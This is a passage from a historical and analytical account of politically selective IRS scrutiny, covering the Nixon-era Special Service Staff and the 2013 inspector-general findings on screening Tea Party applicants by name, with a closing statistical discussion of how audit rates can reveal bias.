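The project grew anyway. In a July 1963 memo, Caplin told Myer Feldman, a White House lawyer, that the IRS planned 10,000 examinations of exempt organizations of all types, including the extremist groups, in 1964. He estimated that each employee-year spent on exempt organizations cost the government about $175,000 that ordinary income tax audits would have brought in. Kennedy telephoned Caplin on July 23 to urge an aggressive program on both sides of the political center. Feldman also helped decide whom the IRS would examine. In August he went over the 24 organizations then on the list with Rogovin and suggested dropping two, and eight days later Rogovin passed that suggestion on to the IRS task force running the project.

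The 10,000 examinations never took place. The task force worked through a list of 24 groups, 19 of them right-wing, and recommended revoking 15 exemptions, 14 of which belonged to right-wing groups. New procedures required the IRS's chief counsel to review these recommendations, and only four were approved. The White House received its last progress report in March 1964, and a later commissioner, Sheldon Cohen, returned the work to normal channels. In 1966 and 1967 the IRS reported revoking seven exemptions, six of which belonged to right-wing groups.

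Each of those revocations may have been correct, since the law restricts the political activity of exempt groups. But examiners who look mainly at right-wing groups will find most of their violations on the right, however fairly they judge each one. The chief counsel's review removed weak cases but could not change which groups had been chosen for examination.

### Criticism from the White House and the Senate

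In early 1969 Tom Charles Huston, an associate counsel to President Nixon, recommended that the IRS examine left-wing exempt organizations. Nixon reportedly agreed. In June Nixon's adviser Arthur Burns told Commissioner Thrower the president was worried that tax-exempt money was supporting groups that stirred up riots on campuses and in cities. Four days later Huston wrote to Roger Barth, then Thrower's assistant, that Nixon was anxious to see "some positive action."

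The Senate was pressing the IRS too. Staff of its Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations had spent six months reading IRS files on activist organizations. At a hearing on June 25, 1969, the subcommittee "raked over the coals" Leon Green, the deputy assistant commissioner for compliance, for the agency's inaction. Green recommended the new unit that day, and his superior, Donald Bacon, supported it. White House aides later regarded Bacon as a hostile Democrat and an obstacle to political audits, so the unit did not depend on Nixon's loyalists.

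The Senate committee found no evidence that the White House had ordered or specifically suggested the unit, but IRS officials kept the White House informed. On July 31 one of them recorded a colleague's complaint that the minutes of a planning meeting were now "over at the White House" and that the new unit might depart from "our original commitments." Once the unit was running, the Senate subcommittee's staff took part directly in its work, while the White House showed little interest for more than 18 months. In October 1975, at a hearing published in the Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities* (1976), Senator Charles Mathias reminded his colleagues that Congress had contributed pressure "in the wrong direction."

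Huston did keep an eye on the unit. Time's *More Evidence* quotes a memo he sent to Nixon's chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, on September 21, 1970. Huston wrote that Nixon wanted the IRS to move against leftist organizations, and that what the government could not do to curb some of these groups through criminal prosecution, "IRS could do by administrative action." He attached a report from Thrower on the "special-service group," which was checking on extremists "on the right or left."

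Huston saw tax enforcement as a substitute for criminal law. A prosecutor had to prove a crime in court, but the IRS could open an examination without persuading anyone outside the agency. Two months later Thrower risked his job to keep Caulfield from running a separate enforcement branch, but the unit Thrower had described to the White House kept operating.

### How a name became a case

The unit began as the Activist Organizations Committee, with members from the IRS's audit, collection, and criminal investigation divisions and from its alcohol, tobacco and firearms division. Its head, Paul Wright, answered to Bacon's office. A later commissioner put its size at eight people, all with top secret clearances. Officials told only those who needed to know about it. One planning paper included a political reason for this secrecy, the risk of "widespread notoriety that would embarrass the Administration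 or any elected officials." The IRS acknowledged the unit in its manual in 1972, after press reports, but did not disclose what the unit did.

The unit first needed names. In August 1969 Bacon asked the FBI for information on organizations "of predominantly dissident or extremist nature" and the people prominent in them. In a memo that the Church Committee published, FBI official D. J. Brennan welcomed the request, writing that such a concentrated program "should deal a blow to dissident elements." The FBI added the unit to its distribution list and began sending reports. By June 1970 it had also sent a list of 2,300 organizations, sorted into "Old Left," "New Left" and "Right Wing," and it later supplied a list of underground newspapers and their editors. The Justice Department contributed computer printouts of between 10,000 and 16,000 names.

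Wright's staff then opened a file on the subject of each FBI report, because they believed they had no authority to destroy the reports and had nowhere else to keep them. They worked through the Justice Department's printouts in the same way. They did not know that the printouts also listed prominent citizens who the department thought might help calm a riot in their area, so they opened files on those people too.

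The files eventually covered about 8,000 individuals and 3,000 groups. At the 1975 hearing, Church read out some of the names, including the Ford Foundation, the Conservative Book Club, the American Library Association, about 50 branches of the National Urban League, the columnist Joseph Alsop, and the chemist Linus Pauling. He asked Donald Alexander, who had become commissioner in 1973, why several of the people were in the files, and Alexander did not know. Some of them may have come from the list of potential peacemakers.

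Once a file existed, the staff checked whether its subject had filed tax returns. If not, they asked a district office to investigate. If the subject had filed, they read the returns for anything that might justify an audit. Wright's unit could not open an audit itself, so the last step was a letter to the district recommending action.

The Special Service Staff never got through all its files. The Senate committee, drawing on the Joint Committee on Internal Revenue Taxation, counted 11,458 of them. The staff had checked the filing records of 4,490 individuals and businesses and 437 exempt organizations, and had referred 225 cases to the districts, fewer than one in 20 of those it had checked.

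By June 1975 these cases had led to tax bills totaling $622,000, according to the Senate committee, though its breakdown of $82,000 from organizations and $580,000 from individuals adds up to $662,000. Four cases accounted for $501,000. The other 221 averaged about $550 or $730 each, depending on which total is right. At the rate Caplin had estimated in 1963, one employee doing ordinary income tax audits for four years would have brought in more than all the unit's referrals.

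### The Meiklejohn Civil Liberties Library

The Meiklejohn Civil Liberties Library, a tax-exempt organization in San Francisco, provided legal materials to lawyers in civil liberties cases. Wright's unit received FBI reports that the library was going to sponsor the Thomas Paine Summer Law School, which had taught left-wing lawyers in 1970. According to these reports, three of the instructors had been associated with the Communist Party and the National Lawyers Guild, a left-wing lawyers' association.

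On March 16, 1971, the unit sent the case to the San Francisco district and recommended an audit. The referral suggested that the library might be supporting causes unrelated to its exempt purpose, or providing paid services to particular lawyers. The Senate committee found no apparent basis in the file for the suggestion about paid services. Most of the remaining evidence was about individuals: one instructor had belonged to the Guild in 1967, and in January 1948, 23 years before the referral, the library's president had received a subscription to the Communist newspaper the Daily Worker, of a kind then available only to party members.

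None of this was evidence of a tax violation. A charity can lose its exemption through its own political activity, but its officers' opinions and past memberships do not count against it unless they show up in its activities. Apart from the instructors' and officers' politics, the referral contained little more than an unsupported guess about paid services.

The district's auditor later told the committee's staff that an allegation that one of the library's principals was a Communist would not be enough to trigger an audit, but he did the audit anyway. He found no evidence that the library had any connection with the summer law school, or that it had done anything else to endanger its exemption.

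The auditor also said that he might have audited the library even if the referral had contained no allegations, because nobody in the exempt organizations branch had heard of it. That reason is politically neutral, but the branch had presumably not heard of many other small charities either, and headquarters had drawn its attention to this one because of the FBI's reports.

### Why district offices seldom refused

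Green and Bacon had counted on the districts to reject cases like this. They trusted the districts because of the 1952 reorganization. Before then, 64 collectors appointed by the president had run tax collection around the country, and congressional investigators found them open to political influence. The reorganization replaced them with civil servants. Headquarters would set general policy, and the district offices, which numbered 58 by the 1970s, would choose the cases. A politician who controlled headquarters would still have to get past local managers who applied tax criteria.

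The Church Committee saw this arrangement as the foundation of "balanced" enforcement, which matches scrutiny to compliance problems. Under this standard, the IRS may audit some groups more than others, such as lawyers in one city or employers in one business district, if it expects to find unpaid tax among them. Enforcement becomes unbalanced when officials choose a group for some other reason, even a good one.

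The committee's main example of a good reason was organized crime. In 1961 the IRS joined a national drive against it, and headquarters set up coordinators who bypassed the district directors. By March 1965 the drive had produced 1,214 convictions. But a Senate investigation that year found that IRS agents had used illegal electronic surveillance, mostly while pursuing organized crime figures. The committee concluded that the trouble arose because officials had removed the usual supervision to concentrate on chosen targets and had put nothing effective in its place. In July 1969 the planners of the Special Service Staff wrote that the unit would work with the Justice Department just as the organized crime program did.

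An agent investigating a specific allegation of tax fraud knows what to look for and when to stop, but one investigating a suspected mobster or radical has no such limit, because the purpose is to find something. Mobsters and radicals are only partly comparable, however, because the IRS suspected mobsters of crimes that often produced untaxed income, while many of the activists had only expressed their views.

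The districts could refuse the unit's cases but rarely did. In 1970, the Detroit office declined to act against officers of an offshoot of Students for a Democratic Society, a radical student group, because it decided that doing so would produce little extra tax. Wright wrote to his superiors that this was "one of the very few declinations" he had received. He accepted Detroit's right to decide, but argued that enforcement could have a "salutary effect" in the battle against "persons bent on destruction of this government," even where it raised little money.

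This was partly because the referrals came from an assistant commissioner's office, and collection officers often treated them as orders. Their procedures also required them to carry out any check that someone requested. In Los Angeles, an officer investigated a person who had earned $2,000 to $3,000 a year and had not filed returns, but whose employer had withheld so much tax that the government owed a refund. In another case, an officer investigated a woman who had complied fully with the law but had the same name as an activist's wife.

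Wright's staff also applied pressure by telephone, which left few records. In St. Louis, an agent recommended three times that the district close a case involving a group that opposed paying taxes for the Vietnam War. His reviewer would normally have agreed, but special procedures applied, so he called Wright's unit first. The unit told him that the end of the war was no reason to close the case, because the group was turning to other problems. The reviewer sent the case back for more work.

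Employees were also less likely to refuse because each district received so few cases. The 225 referrals averaged about four per district over four years. An employee in San Francisco or St. Louis who saw an odd request from headquarters had no way of knowing that offices all over the country were getting similar ones. Wright's unit had far more names than the McGovern list, but it sent them out a few at a time, each with a tax question attached.

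Two senior IRS officials described more resistance. Green testified that the districts had closed many cases for lack of tax grounds, and Alexander told the Church Committee that the agency had held up well. Wright's 1970 complaint is better evidence of how often districts turned cases down at the outset, because he was receiving their answers at the time. His account and the officials' could both be true if districts accepted most referrals, reviewed them, and closed them without further action. The Senate committee could not determine how many referrals without an adequate tax reason led to an investigation.

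### Testing the founders' defense

Green, Bacon and the other founders testified that they had never meant to enforce the tax laws along ideological lines. They said the unit was supposed to gather information and pass it to the districts, which would then treat activists like anyone else.

Some evidence supports this. Green and Bacon denied the unit the power to open audits because they feared that regular contact with the FBI would give its staff the outlook of an intelligence agency. Some of its work concerned real tax questions, such as whether exempt organizations were engaging in politics, whether donors were deducting gifts to groups that did not qualify, and whether leaders were pocketing their groups' money. In a later schedule of its records, the IRS described the unit as a focal point for information on tax strikes, tax resistance and tax protests.

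But that description fits only a small part of the files. People who refuse to pay taxes are an obvious concern for a tax agency, but the files also covered the American Library Association and branches of the National Urban League. Bacon asked the FBI about dissidents and extremists but did not ask for evidence of unpaid tax. The Harvard Crimson reported that Senator Lowell Weicker had released an IRS memo on the unit's formation. Weicker said the memo discussed ways to use the tax laws against groups it called activist, ideological, radical, militant or subversive.

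Even fair treatment in the districts would not have solved the problem. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 people owe unpaid tax, whatever their politics. If the IRS checks 1,000 activists but only 10 out of 1,000 other people, it will find about 50 offenders among the activists and probably one or none among the others. Each of those 50 tax bills could be correct, and the activists would still have been singled out for their politics. The problem remains even though the unit watched both left and right. The FBI's list included right-wing groups, but people with unremarkable opinions had little reason to fear that Wright's staff would open a file on them.

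The defense would be stronger if activists had turned out to be unusually bad taxpayers. The Senate committee thought the results disproved this, because the unit referred few cases and most of them produced little tax. The figures give the committee's view some support but don't settle the matter, because nobody ran the same checks on a comparable group of ordinary taxpayers. They do show that the unit did not find the widespread evasion its critics in the Senate had expected.

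The most damaging evidence came from Green. He usually read the reports Wright sent every two weeks, and he noticed early on that Wright believed he was helping to save the country from extremists. Green also admitted that the unit had referred some cases to the districts only because of the ideology of the people or groups. He and Bacon may well have intended ordinary tax enforcement in 1969, but by late 1970, at the latest, Green had reason to know that the unit was doing something else and that the districts he relied on to restrain it seldom refused its cases.

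### Alexander closes the unit

Donald Alexander had already read about the unit in the press when he took office as commissioner on May 29, 1973, and he held a meeting about it the next day. He later told the Church Committee that the people at the meeting had not fully informed him. He had seen a paper on the unit's mission, dated November 1972, but believed a regional office had written it. Some of the people at the meeting knew that headquarters had written it.

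The paper described the unit's subjects as extremists, both violent and "so-called Non-Violent." They included people who burned draft cards, traveled to Cuba or North Vietnam, or organized and attended rock festivals "which attract youth and narcotics." Alexander said that he disliked rock music too, but could find nothing in the tax code about rock festivals. He asked the regional commissioner for the North Atlantic states why the regional office had issued the paper, and learned on August 8 that it had come from headquarters. He could have corrected a regional office's attitude, but because headquarters had written the paper, he concluded that the problem was the unit itself. He ordered its abolition on August 9.

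The press may also have influenced the timing. According to Time's *Stealth and Taxes*, the magazine began looking into the unit after John Dean testified about White House misuse of the IRS, and the agency disbanded the unit three days after Time disclosed the size of its files. Alexander did not mention that article in his account. He had been asking questions about the paper before he gave the order, but the publicity would have made delay harder to defend.

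Alexander ordered the IRS to keep the files intact so that congressional committees could find out what was in them. He said that once the committees had finished, he wanted to burn the files on the Ellipse, the park south of the White House.

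## Screening exemption applicants by name: the 2013 findings

In the spring of 2010, nearly 37 years after Donald Alexander closed the Special Service Staff, IRS employees again began singling out political groups for scrutiny. This time the groups had applied for tax-exempt status. Staff in the Cincinnati office searched the applications for "Tea Party" and similar names and sent the matches to a specialist. The IRS then did no work on most of these applications for more than a year.

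The main evidence is TIGTA's report of May 14, 2013. The Senate Finance Committee's bipartisan 2015 report, *The Internal Revenue Service's Processing of 501(c)(3) and 501(c)(4) Applications*, adds detail about the managers involved. It draws on more than 30 interviews and 1.5 million pages of documents.

### What the inspectors examined

TIGTA began its audit because members of Congress and news reports had raised concerns about how the IRS treated applicants. The applicants alleged that the agency had singled out certain groups, delayed their applications, and asked them for unnecessary information. Inspectors examined these allegations in Washington and Cincinnati from June 2012 to February 2013. In June 2013, Inspector General J. Russell George told a congressional subcommittee that all three were true (George, 2013, *TIGTA Says IRS Targeting Allegations Were Substantiated*).

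The inspectors pulled 636 application files. These included all 298 applications the IRS had set aside as potentially political by May 31, 2012, two of which were too incomplete to judge. The inspectors also drew two random samples of applications from section 501(c)(4) social welfare groups to see whether the IRS had overlooked any political cases. One sample had 94 of the 2,051 applications the IRS had closed with few or no questions, and the other had 244 of the 2,459 that had needed more information.

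The inspectors did not decide whether any applicant deserved tax-exempt status, look at audits of groups that already had it, or sort applicants by political leaning. In a letter to Congress that July, TIGTA (2013) said it would be inappropriate for an inspector general to label groups conservative or liberal, and that it had checked only for the names the IRS said it had used. News reports were less careful, and MPR News' *Ousted IRS chief regrets treatment of tea party* (2013) described the finding as one about "tea party and other conservative groups." According to the Press Herald, a second TIGTA report in 2017 identified as many as 146 cases in which the IRS may have singled out liberal-leaning groups.

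The report is weakest on who was responsible. The inspectors could not determine who in Cincinnati had written the criteria. They asked IRS officials whether anyone outside the agency had influenced the criteria, and all said no. At a hearing three days after the report came out, George said he had no evidence to contradict these denials, but he was still investigating.

### How the criteria changed

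In January 2010 the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* decision freed corporations, including nonprofit ones, to spend without limit on independent election advertising. Tax-exempt groups other than charities spent $133 million on federal candidates that year and $315 million in 2012. The press and members of Congress soon asked whether some social welfare groups were really political organizations.

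The first application to attract notice in Cincinnati had arrived by February 2010. Little about it is public, because TIGTA had to black out the details as confidential return information. Around March 1 a manager asked a specialist to search for similar applications. The specialist looked for "Tea Party," "Patriots" and "9/12" (a reference to the 9/12 Project, a related conservative movement), and for other names that sounded political, such as "We the People." By April 5 the specialist had a list of 18 applications, three of which the IRS had already approved.

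Before August 2010, Cincinnati managers sent staff a separate email about each kind of application to watch for. That month they replaced the emails with a spreadsheet, the "Be On the Look Out" or BOLO list. It covered suspected abuses, new issues, and cases that needed a specialist. The entry for political cases changed several times, and screeners did not always follow the written version.

| Date | Applications to set aside | Source of the criteria |
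|---|---|---|
| March–April 2010 | "Tea Party," "Patriots," "9/12" and other political-sounding names | A search that a Cincinnati manager requested |
| August 2010 | Local organizations in the Tea Party movement | The first BOLO list, with approval from first-line managers only |
| June 2011 | Files that mentioned the three names, dealt with government spending, debt or taxes, criticized how the country was run, or proposed public education to "make America a better place to live" | Screeners' own interpretation of the list |
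| July 2011 | Groups involved in politics, lobbying or advocacy | Lois Lerner, director of the exempt organizations office, and her staff |
| January 2012 | Political action groups concerned with limiting or expanding government, teaching the Constitution, or social and economic reform | Cincinnati staff, without executive approval |
| May 2012 | Groups with signs of significant political campaign intervention | The director of rulings and agreements, in Washington |

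Nobody had approved the June 2011 criteria as a policy. They came to light when the Washington office asked Cincinnati how it was identifying Tea Party cases, and managers there compiled the screeners' answers. None of the criteria concerned whether a group planned to support or oppose a candidate. Better Roads Now, the imaginary group, holds town meetings on highway spending and buys October advertisements attacking a governor. Screeners could have set its application aside because the meetings, though harmless, concern government spending. An otherwise identical group that held meetings about reading lessons could have bought the same advertisements without attracting notice.

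Lerner heard about the criteria at a briefing on June 29, 2011, and told her staff to change them immediately. The new version removed the names and policy positions, but it covered lobbying and general advocacy, which social welfare groups may do without limit. The Cincinnati team found it too broad to be useful, and in January 2012 they went back to selecting groups by the issues those groups cared about. The revised criteria included the phrase "limiting/expanding government", which covered both sides of an argument, but a group can hold strong views on the size of government without mentioning a candidate.

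IRS officials in Washington did not notice the January 2012 change for about three months. The May 2012 rule finally matched the legal test, and an accompanying memorandum required three levels of approval, up to the director of rulings and agreements, for any further change. The improper criteria were in use for more than 18 months in total, before July 2011 and again after January 2012.

### The claim that "Tea Party" was shorthand

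Two early lists of cases give some support to the Cincinnati employees' claim that "Tea Party" was their shorthand for any application that might involve campaigning. Some groups on Cincinnati's April 2010 list of "Tea Party" cases did not have those words in their names, nor did 18 of the 40 groups on a list that the technical office in Washington drew up that October. About two-thirds of the 298 applications the IRS had set aside by May 2012 came from groups without "Tea Party", "Patriots" or "9/12" in their names. The director of rulings and agreements argued that this showed the selection was not politically biased.

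But a conservative group can call itself anything, so different names do not prove that the groups differed in their politics. Shorthand works only among people who know what it stands for. The August 2010 entry described "various local organizations in the Tea Party movement," and a screener who took it at face value would have had no reason to set aside a left-wing campaign group for review.

Two months after the report came out, the IRS gave TIGTA two documents from July 2010 that it had not handed over during the audit. In one, the specialist then responsible for the political cases wrote that "'Progressive' applications are not considered 'Tea Parties'." That sentence is hard to reconcile with the use of "Tea Party" as a term for all political cases. The specialist may have been describing a separate procedure for progressive groups, since both documents linked the word "Progressive"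 to current political activity. The inspectors had not known about the documents then, so they had not asked anyone what the sentence meant.

### Thirteen months without progress

The applications that screeners set aside went to what the IRS later called the advocacy team. At first, the team was one specialist in Cincinnati, who began work in April 2010 with help from the technical office in Washington. A Washington employee reviewed the specialist's letters before they went out. By October, the team had started 40 cases and closed none. That month the cases passed to a different specialist, who did not work on them while waiting for guidance from Washington.

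The program manager in Cincinnati thought work was continuing. Her staff had asked for a standard letter to send to every applicant, and in November the technical office told her that the cases differed too much for one letter. She asked for news in December and again in January, and heard in February that letters were on the way. On March 31, 2011, she wrote that Cincinnati should keep working on the cases as far as it could in the meantime, but the specialist kept waiting. The director of rulings and agreements later called this a miscommunication.

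Meanwhile, the technical office in Washington had taken two Tea Party applications to work on itself as test cases, to learn how to handle the others. The Senate Finance Committee concluded that managers relied on these test cases for too long. In July 2011 Lerner's office decided to write a guide for handling the applications. That autumn a Washington specialist sorted the waiting cases using their electronic files, but the program manager could not tell from the results whether to close a case or investigate it further. The acting director of rulings and agreements thought the draft guide was "too lawyerly" to use. The Cincinnati office still received the draft in November, 13 months after work on the cases had stopped, and the IRS never finished it.

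Managers higher up could have stepped in much earlier. In April 2010 the technical office prepared its first sensitive case report on the Tea Party applications, the kind of report from which Nixon's Treasury secretary had learned of the O'Brien payments. Lerner received a chart summarizing such reports. The Senate Finance Committee found that she knew about the applications by April or May 2010 but did not tell her superiors about the serious delays. It also found that some managers had not read the reports they received.

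Confusion of this kind can delay any group's application. But the IRS's Cincinnati office had selected these applicants for the queue using criteria that named one political movement, so groups in that movement bore a large share of the delay.

Events in 2012 suggest that much of the delay was avoidable. In May, headquarters staff held a two-day workshop in Cincinnati, then spent about three weeks with the local specialists sorting every open case by how much more work it needed. The team had approved six of the 298 applications before the workshop, and the IRS had approved another 102 by December.

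By December 17, 2012, the IRS had approved 108 of the 296 applications with complete files and denied none. Applicants had withdrawn 28, and the other 160 had been open for an average of 574 days. In fiscal year 2012, the IRS took an average of 238 days to finish applications that required more information, and all but two of the 160 had already been open longer than that.

The comparison between 574 and 238 days is rough. The 160 cases were still open, so their final waits would average more than 574 days. But the 574-day average leaves out the 108 approvals, some of which may have come sooner. Neither problem could explain why 129 groups had been waiting for more than a year.

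If the IRS takes more than 270 days over a charity's application, the charity can ask a court to decide it. Of the 89 charities among the political cases, 32 had waited that long by May 2012 and had answered every IRS letter on time. None had sued by the time the inspectors finished their work, though lawsuits followed.

### Questions about donors and opinions

In January 2012 the team, which by then had several specialists, began sending letters with questions. Some groups had not heard from the IRS in more than a year. The letters gave them the standard two or three weeks to reply.

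One version of the letter asked for the name of every donor, the amount and date of each gift, how the group had spent the money, and whether the donor had run or planned to run for public office. Other letters asked about the political affiliations of officers and speakers, the group's position on every issue important to it, and what people had talked about at its events. Managers had not reviewed the questions before the letters went out.

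After complaints appeared in the press, IRS headquarters staff reviewed the letters and identified seven types of unnecessary questions. TIGTA used the agency's own list as its standard, so the IRS could hardly argue that the inspectors had been too strict. They checked the files of all 170 groups that had received letters and found unnecessary questions in 98 of them, or 58 percent.

The team asked 27 groups for information about donors, and 13 of them had "Tea Party," "Patriots" or "9/12" in their names. The requests risked exposing donors, because the IRS would have to make the donor information in a group's file public if it approved the application. The IRS would have had to keep the same information secret if the group had supplied it after gaining exemption.

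Lerner stopped the letters on February 29, 2012, and her office gave applicants 60 more days to reply. In March the deputy commissioner for services and enforcement asked a senior adviser to find out what was happening in Cincinnati. That inquiry led to the workshop in May. The IRS sent 15 groups a shorter set of questions. It told 12 others that it had approved their applications and no longer needed answers. It also said it had destroyed the donor lists it should not have requested.

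### How well names worked as a screen

TIGTA measured how often the IRS's screening caught applications that didn't need a closer look and how often it missed ones that did. To decide which applications needed a closer look, TIGTA used the test the IRS had adopted in May 2012, which was whether an application showed signs of significant political campaign intervention.

Inspectors found no signs of significant campaigning in 91, or 31 percent, of 296 applications that the IRS had set aside. IRS officials disagreed, saying that applicants often described their plans vaguely or did not understand what counted as campaigning, and that staff knew from experience which activities to question. The objection has some merit, because the inspectors judged the original applications, and specialists sometimes found evidence of campaigning later. But the files did not record why anyone had selected these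 91 applications, so officials could only explain the selections after the fact.

The random samples give an estimate of how many applications the IRS missed. Of the 94 sampled applications that it had closed with few or no questions, two (2.13 percent) showed signs of significant campaigning, which implies about 44 among all 2,051. In the larger sample, seven of the 244 files were missing or incomplete, and 14 of the other 237 should have gone to the advocacy team. If the same share of files was unusable among all 2,459 applications, the IRS missed about 141.

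The two estimates total 185 missed applications, but the samples were small. At 90 percent confidence, the first estimate ranges from 8 to 134 and the second from 84 to 198. Both groups avoided the 13-month halt, but applicants in the first got through with hardly any questions, while those in the second still had to satisfy an ordinary specialist.

The names were a useful clue in one respect, because groups that had one were more likely to show signs of campaigning than the other groups the IRS set aside. According to the Press Herald, 96 of the groups set aside had one of the three names. Only 17 of the 91 applications without signs of campaigning came from these groups. The error rate was therefore about 18 percent for groups with the names and about 37 percent for the others.

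The larger random sample contained 22 applications that belonged with the team, including the 14 that screeners had missed and eight that they had correctly sent. Five of the 22 came from groups with one of the three names, and screeners had sent all five. They had sent only three of the 17 from other groups. That is a wide gap, though the numbers are small. Searching by name can find the campaigners in one movement, but it treats campaigners unequally because it overlooks most of those outside that movement.

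The IRS's search did not catch every group with "Tea Party," "Patriots" or "9/12" in its name. In June 2013 TIGTA told Representative Sander Levin, a Democrat, that all applications from such groups had received extra scrutiny, but it corrected this in July. Among the 4,510 applications from which it had drawn its samples, it had found 12 with one of these names that the IRS had not set aside by the end of May 2012. The IRS had approved four of the 12 in 2010 and 2011, and later put another four on its list of political cases. TIGTA's original statement was true only of the samples, and the audit report mentions just five such applications in them.

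The IRS performed poorly overall, even on generous assumptions. Of the 298 applications it set aside, 89 came from charities, so at most 209 came from social welfare groups. If all 209 had shown signs of campaigning, and the IRS had missed another 185, it would have caught only 53 percent of the social welfare groups that needed a closer look.

Nobody knows how many charities the IRS missed, because the samples covered only 501(c)(4) applications. This gap is serious because the IRS received about 60,000 charity applications a year, compared with 3,357 from social welfare groups in their busiest year. The law also bans charities from campaigning altogether, so an inspector who found a planned endorsement in a charity's application would not have had to decide whether it was the group's primary activity.

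### The IRS's objections

Joseph Grant, the acting head of the tax-exempt division, replied to a draft of the report on April 30, 2013. He admitted that selecting applications by name was wrong, that there had been delays, and that some questions had gone too far. But he defended the decision to send political cases to one team. He wrote that the IRS had done the same with credit counseling organizations so that trained staff could treat similar applications consistently. He also noted that the "primary activity" test was hard to apply, and that many applicants had said they would not campaign but described plans that looked like campaigning.

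Grant also argued that the results supported the agency's approach. By then the IRS had approved more than 120 of the applications, and in his view many of those groups had qualified only after answering further questions. He complained that the report seemed to treat approvals as proof that the IRS should not have looked closely. TIGTA answered that it wanted the IRS to review every application before approving it, and that it objected to the criteria for choosing which ones went to the team.

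TIGTA had the stronger argument, because Grant was defending the use of a specialist team, which TIGTA had not criticized. Such a team is a sensible way to handle difficult cases, but that does not justify using names to decide which cases are difficult. Grant was right that an approval does not show that the questions were pointless, just as a clean audit does not show that the IRS had no reason to open it. But the approvals also could not show that the IRS had chosen the right applicants to question.

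Grant added that the team had treated all its cases alike, whether or not staff had selected them by name. Even if that is true, equal treatment did not help groups that should never have been sent to the team or affect campaigners whom screeners had overlooked.

The IRS accepted seven of TIGTA's nine recommendations and offered alternatives to the other two. TIGTA wanted staff to record why they had chosen each application for closer review. The IRS said it would look into whether the extra paperwork would cause delays, and TIGTA replied that a brief note would hardly matter when cases had been open for an average of 574 days. TIGTA also wanted the IRS to write guidance on political cases and publish it online, but the IRS offered only training. TIGTA pointed out that published guidance might reduce the number of vague applications that Grant had complained about. The IRS had said in 2007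 that posting such guides on its website would reduce delays.

Grant wrote that the agency had resolved the problems. TIGTA disagreed, because many of the cases were still open and the IRS had not finished the changes it had promised.

### Lerner's apology and the departures

The public learned of the problem from Lerner on May 10, 2013, four days before the report came out. At an American Bar Association meeting of tax lawyers, someone asked her about the Tea Party applications. According to a transcript on Election Law Blog, she said that staff in Cincinnati had selected cases simply because of names such as "Tea Party" or "Patriots," and that this was wrong. She also acknowledged the delays and the unnecessary questions, and said the IRS should apologize. The NPR host Robert Siegel, introducing a report by Overby (2013) that day, said her admission followed more than a year of denials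 by the agency.

Celia Roady, the lawyer who asked the question, sat on an IRS advisory committee, and the acting commissioner, Steven Miller, later told Congress that the exchange had been prepared in advance. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *IRS Official Takes Tough Questions at Contentious Hearing* reports that Lerner had appeared before a House subcommittee two days before the lawyers' meeting and had not mentioned what she knew. Levin, the senior Democrat on the full committee, called for her to step down.

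Lerner told the lawyers that her staff had acted without political bias and had wanted an efficient way to handle applications from social welfare groups, which had more than doubled from about 1,500 in 2010 to over 3,400 in 2012. Most of this growth came after the search for Tea Party names had begun. The IRS's own figures, which TIGTA published without checking, show 1,751 such applications in fiscal year 2009 and 1,735 in the year that ended in September 2010, so a general increase in applications cannot explain a search that started in March 2010. Political applications may still have increased within that steady total, as the IRS maintained.

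Lerner also said that the IRS had taken steps to fix the problem as soon as it found out. She did order new criteria immediately after the June 2011 briefing, but by then she had known about the Tea Party applications for more than a year, and her office did not approve a significant number of them until the following summer.

Miller had lost his job by the time he testified on May 17. Lerner's time as director, which began in 2006, also ended that month. President Barack Obama ordered his Treasury secretary, Jack Lew, to carry out all nine recommendations, including the two the IRS had resisted. Lew passed the order to the new acting commissioner, Daniel Werfel.

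On June 20 the IRS suspended the BOLO list and similar lists. TIGTA's *Status of Actions Taken to Improve the Processing of Tax-Exempt Applications* (2015) reports that all 85 employees in a random sample told inspectors they no longer used any such list. The Senate Finance Committee found that some employees had continued to screen Tea Party applications by name even after the committee began its own investigation in May 2013. Both findings may be correct, since the inspectors did not start their follow-up until that November.

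The IRS went further in 2014 and stopped sending applications that involved political activity to a special team. A social welfare group whose only unresolved issue was politics could choose a faster route by declaring, under penalty of perjury, that it would devote at least 60 percent of its spending and working time to social welfare and no more than 40 percent to campaigns. This gave applicants a number to plan around, but the legal definition of "primary activity" remained as vague as before.

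By the end of the follow-up audit, the IRS had finished 149 of the 160 cases that were open in December 2012. The Washington Times (2015) reported that ten Tea Party groups were still waiting for a decision in August 2015.

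## Telling political bias from chance and poor management

In August 2015, the two leaders of the Senate Finance Committee endorsed the same findings from their IRS investigation but disagreed about the cause (Hatch and Wyden, 2015, *Hatch, Wyden at Odds Over IRS Investigation Report Conclusions*). Orrin Hatch, the Republican chairman, blamed politics, while Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat, blamed only bad management. Both had access to the confidential files, but a delay can look the same in a file whether malice, chance or a careless manager caused it.

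Investigators can compare the number of audits with what is normal for similar taxpayers, compare how the IRS treated groups on opposite sides of politics, or look for evidence of what officials intended. They have tried all three methods on the IRS, with mixed results.

### Counting audits against a normal rate

In 1973 the staff of the Joint Committee on Internal Revenue Taxation checked whether the IRS had audited the McGovern supporters on a list that John Dean gave to Commissioner Walters. After six months of work, the staff reported its findings in *Investigation into certain charges of use of Internal Revenue Service* (1973). According to the UPI story *Investigation Indicates IRS Resisted Political Pressure* (Feinsilber, 1973), the list had 575 names, and the IRS had audited these people about twice as often as was normal for their income brackets.

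The staff nevertheless found no evidence that the IRS had audited anyone on the list to harass them. Laurence Woodworth, the committee's chief of staff, told reporters that people on the list tended to claim more entertainment expenses and other deductions that auditors like to check. The list included actors, a film producer and wealthy donors. One person on it had paid more than $1 million in tax in a single year.

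Woodworth's explanation is plausible, because an income bracket is a crude basis for comparison. A producer who deducts dinners with clients and a surgeon on a salary may earn the same amount but face very different odds of an audit. It would be better to compare people on the list with people who were not on it but had similar incomes and deductions. If the IRS audited both groups equally often, being on the list made no difference. Any audit that began before Dean handed over the list in September 1972 also could not have resulted from it.

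Even a good comparison can miss a small number of political audits. Suppose, for illustration, that the IRS audits 2 percent of people like those on the list. It would then audit about 11 or 12 of the 575 (575 × 0.02 = 11.5). The actual number would vary by chance, typically by about 3.4 (the standard deviation, which is the square root of 575 × 0.02 × 0.98). Roughly 19 times out of 20, the IRS would audit between 5 and 18 people.

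If the audit rate doubled, the total would be 23. Chance alone would produce a total at least that high less than once in 500 tries, so an investigator would need another explanation, such as unusual deductions or politics. But if the White House persuaded the IRS to audit five people it would otherwise have left alone, the expected total would rise only to 16 or 17. An investigator who became suspicious at 19 audits would miss the scheme about three times out of four.

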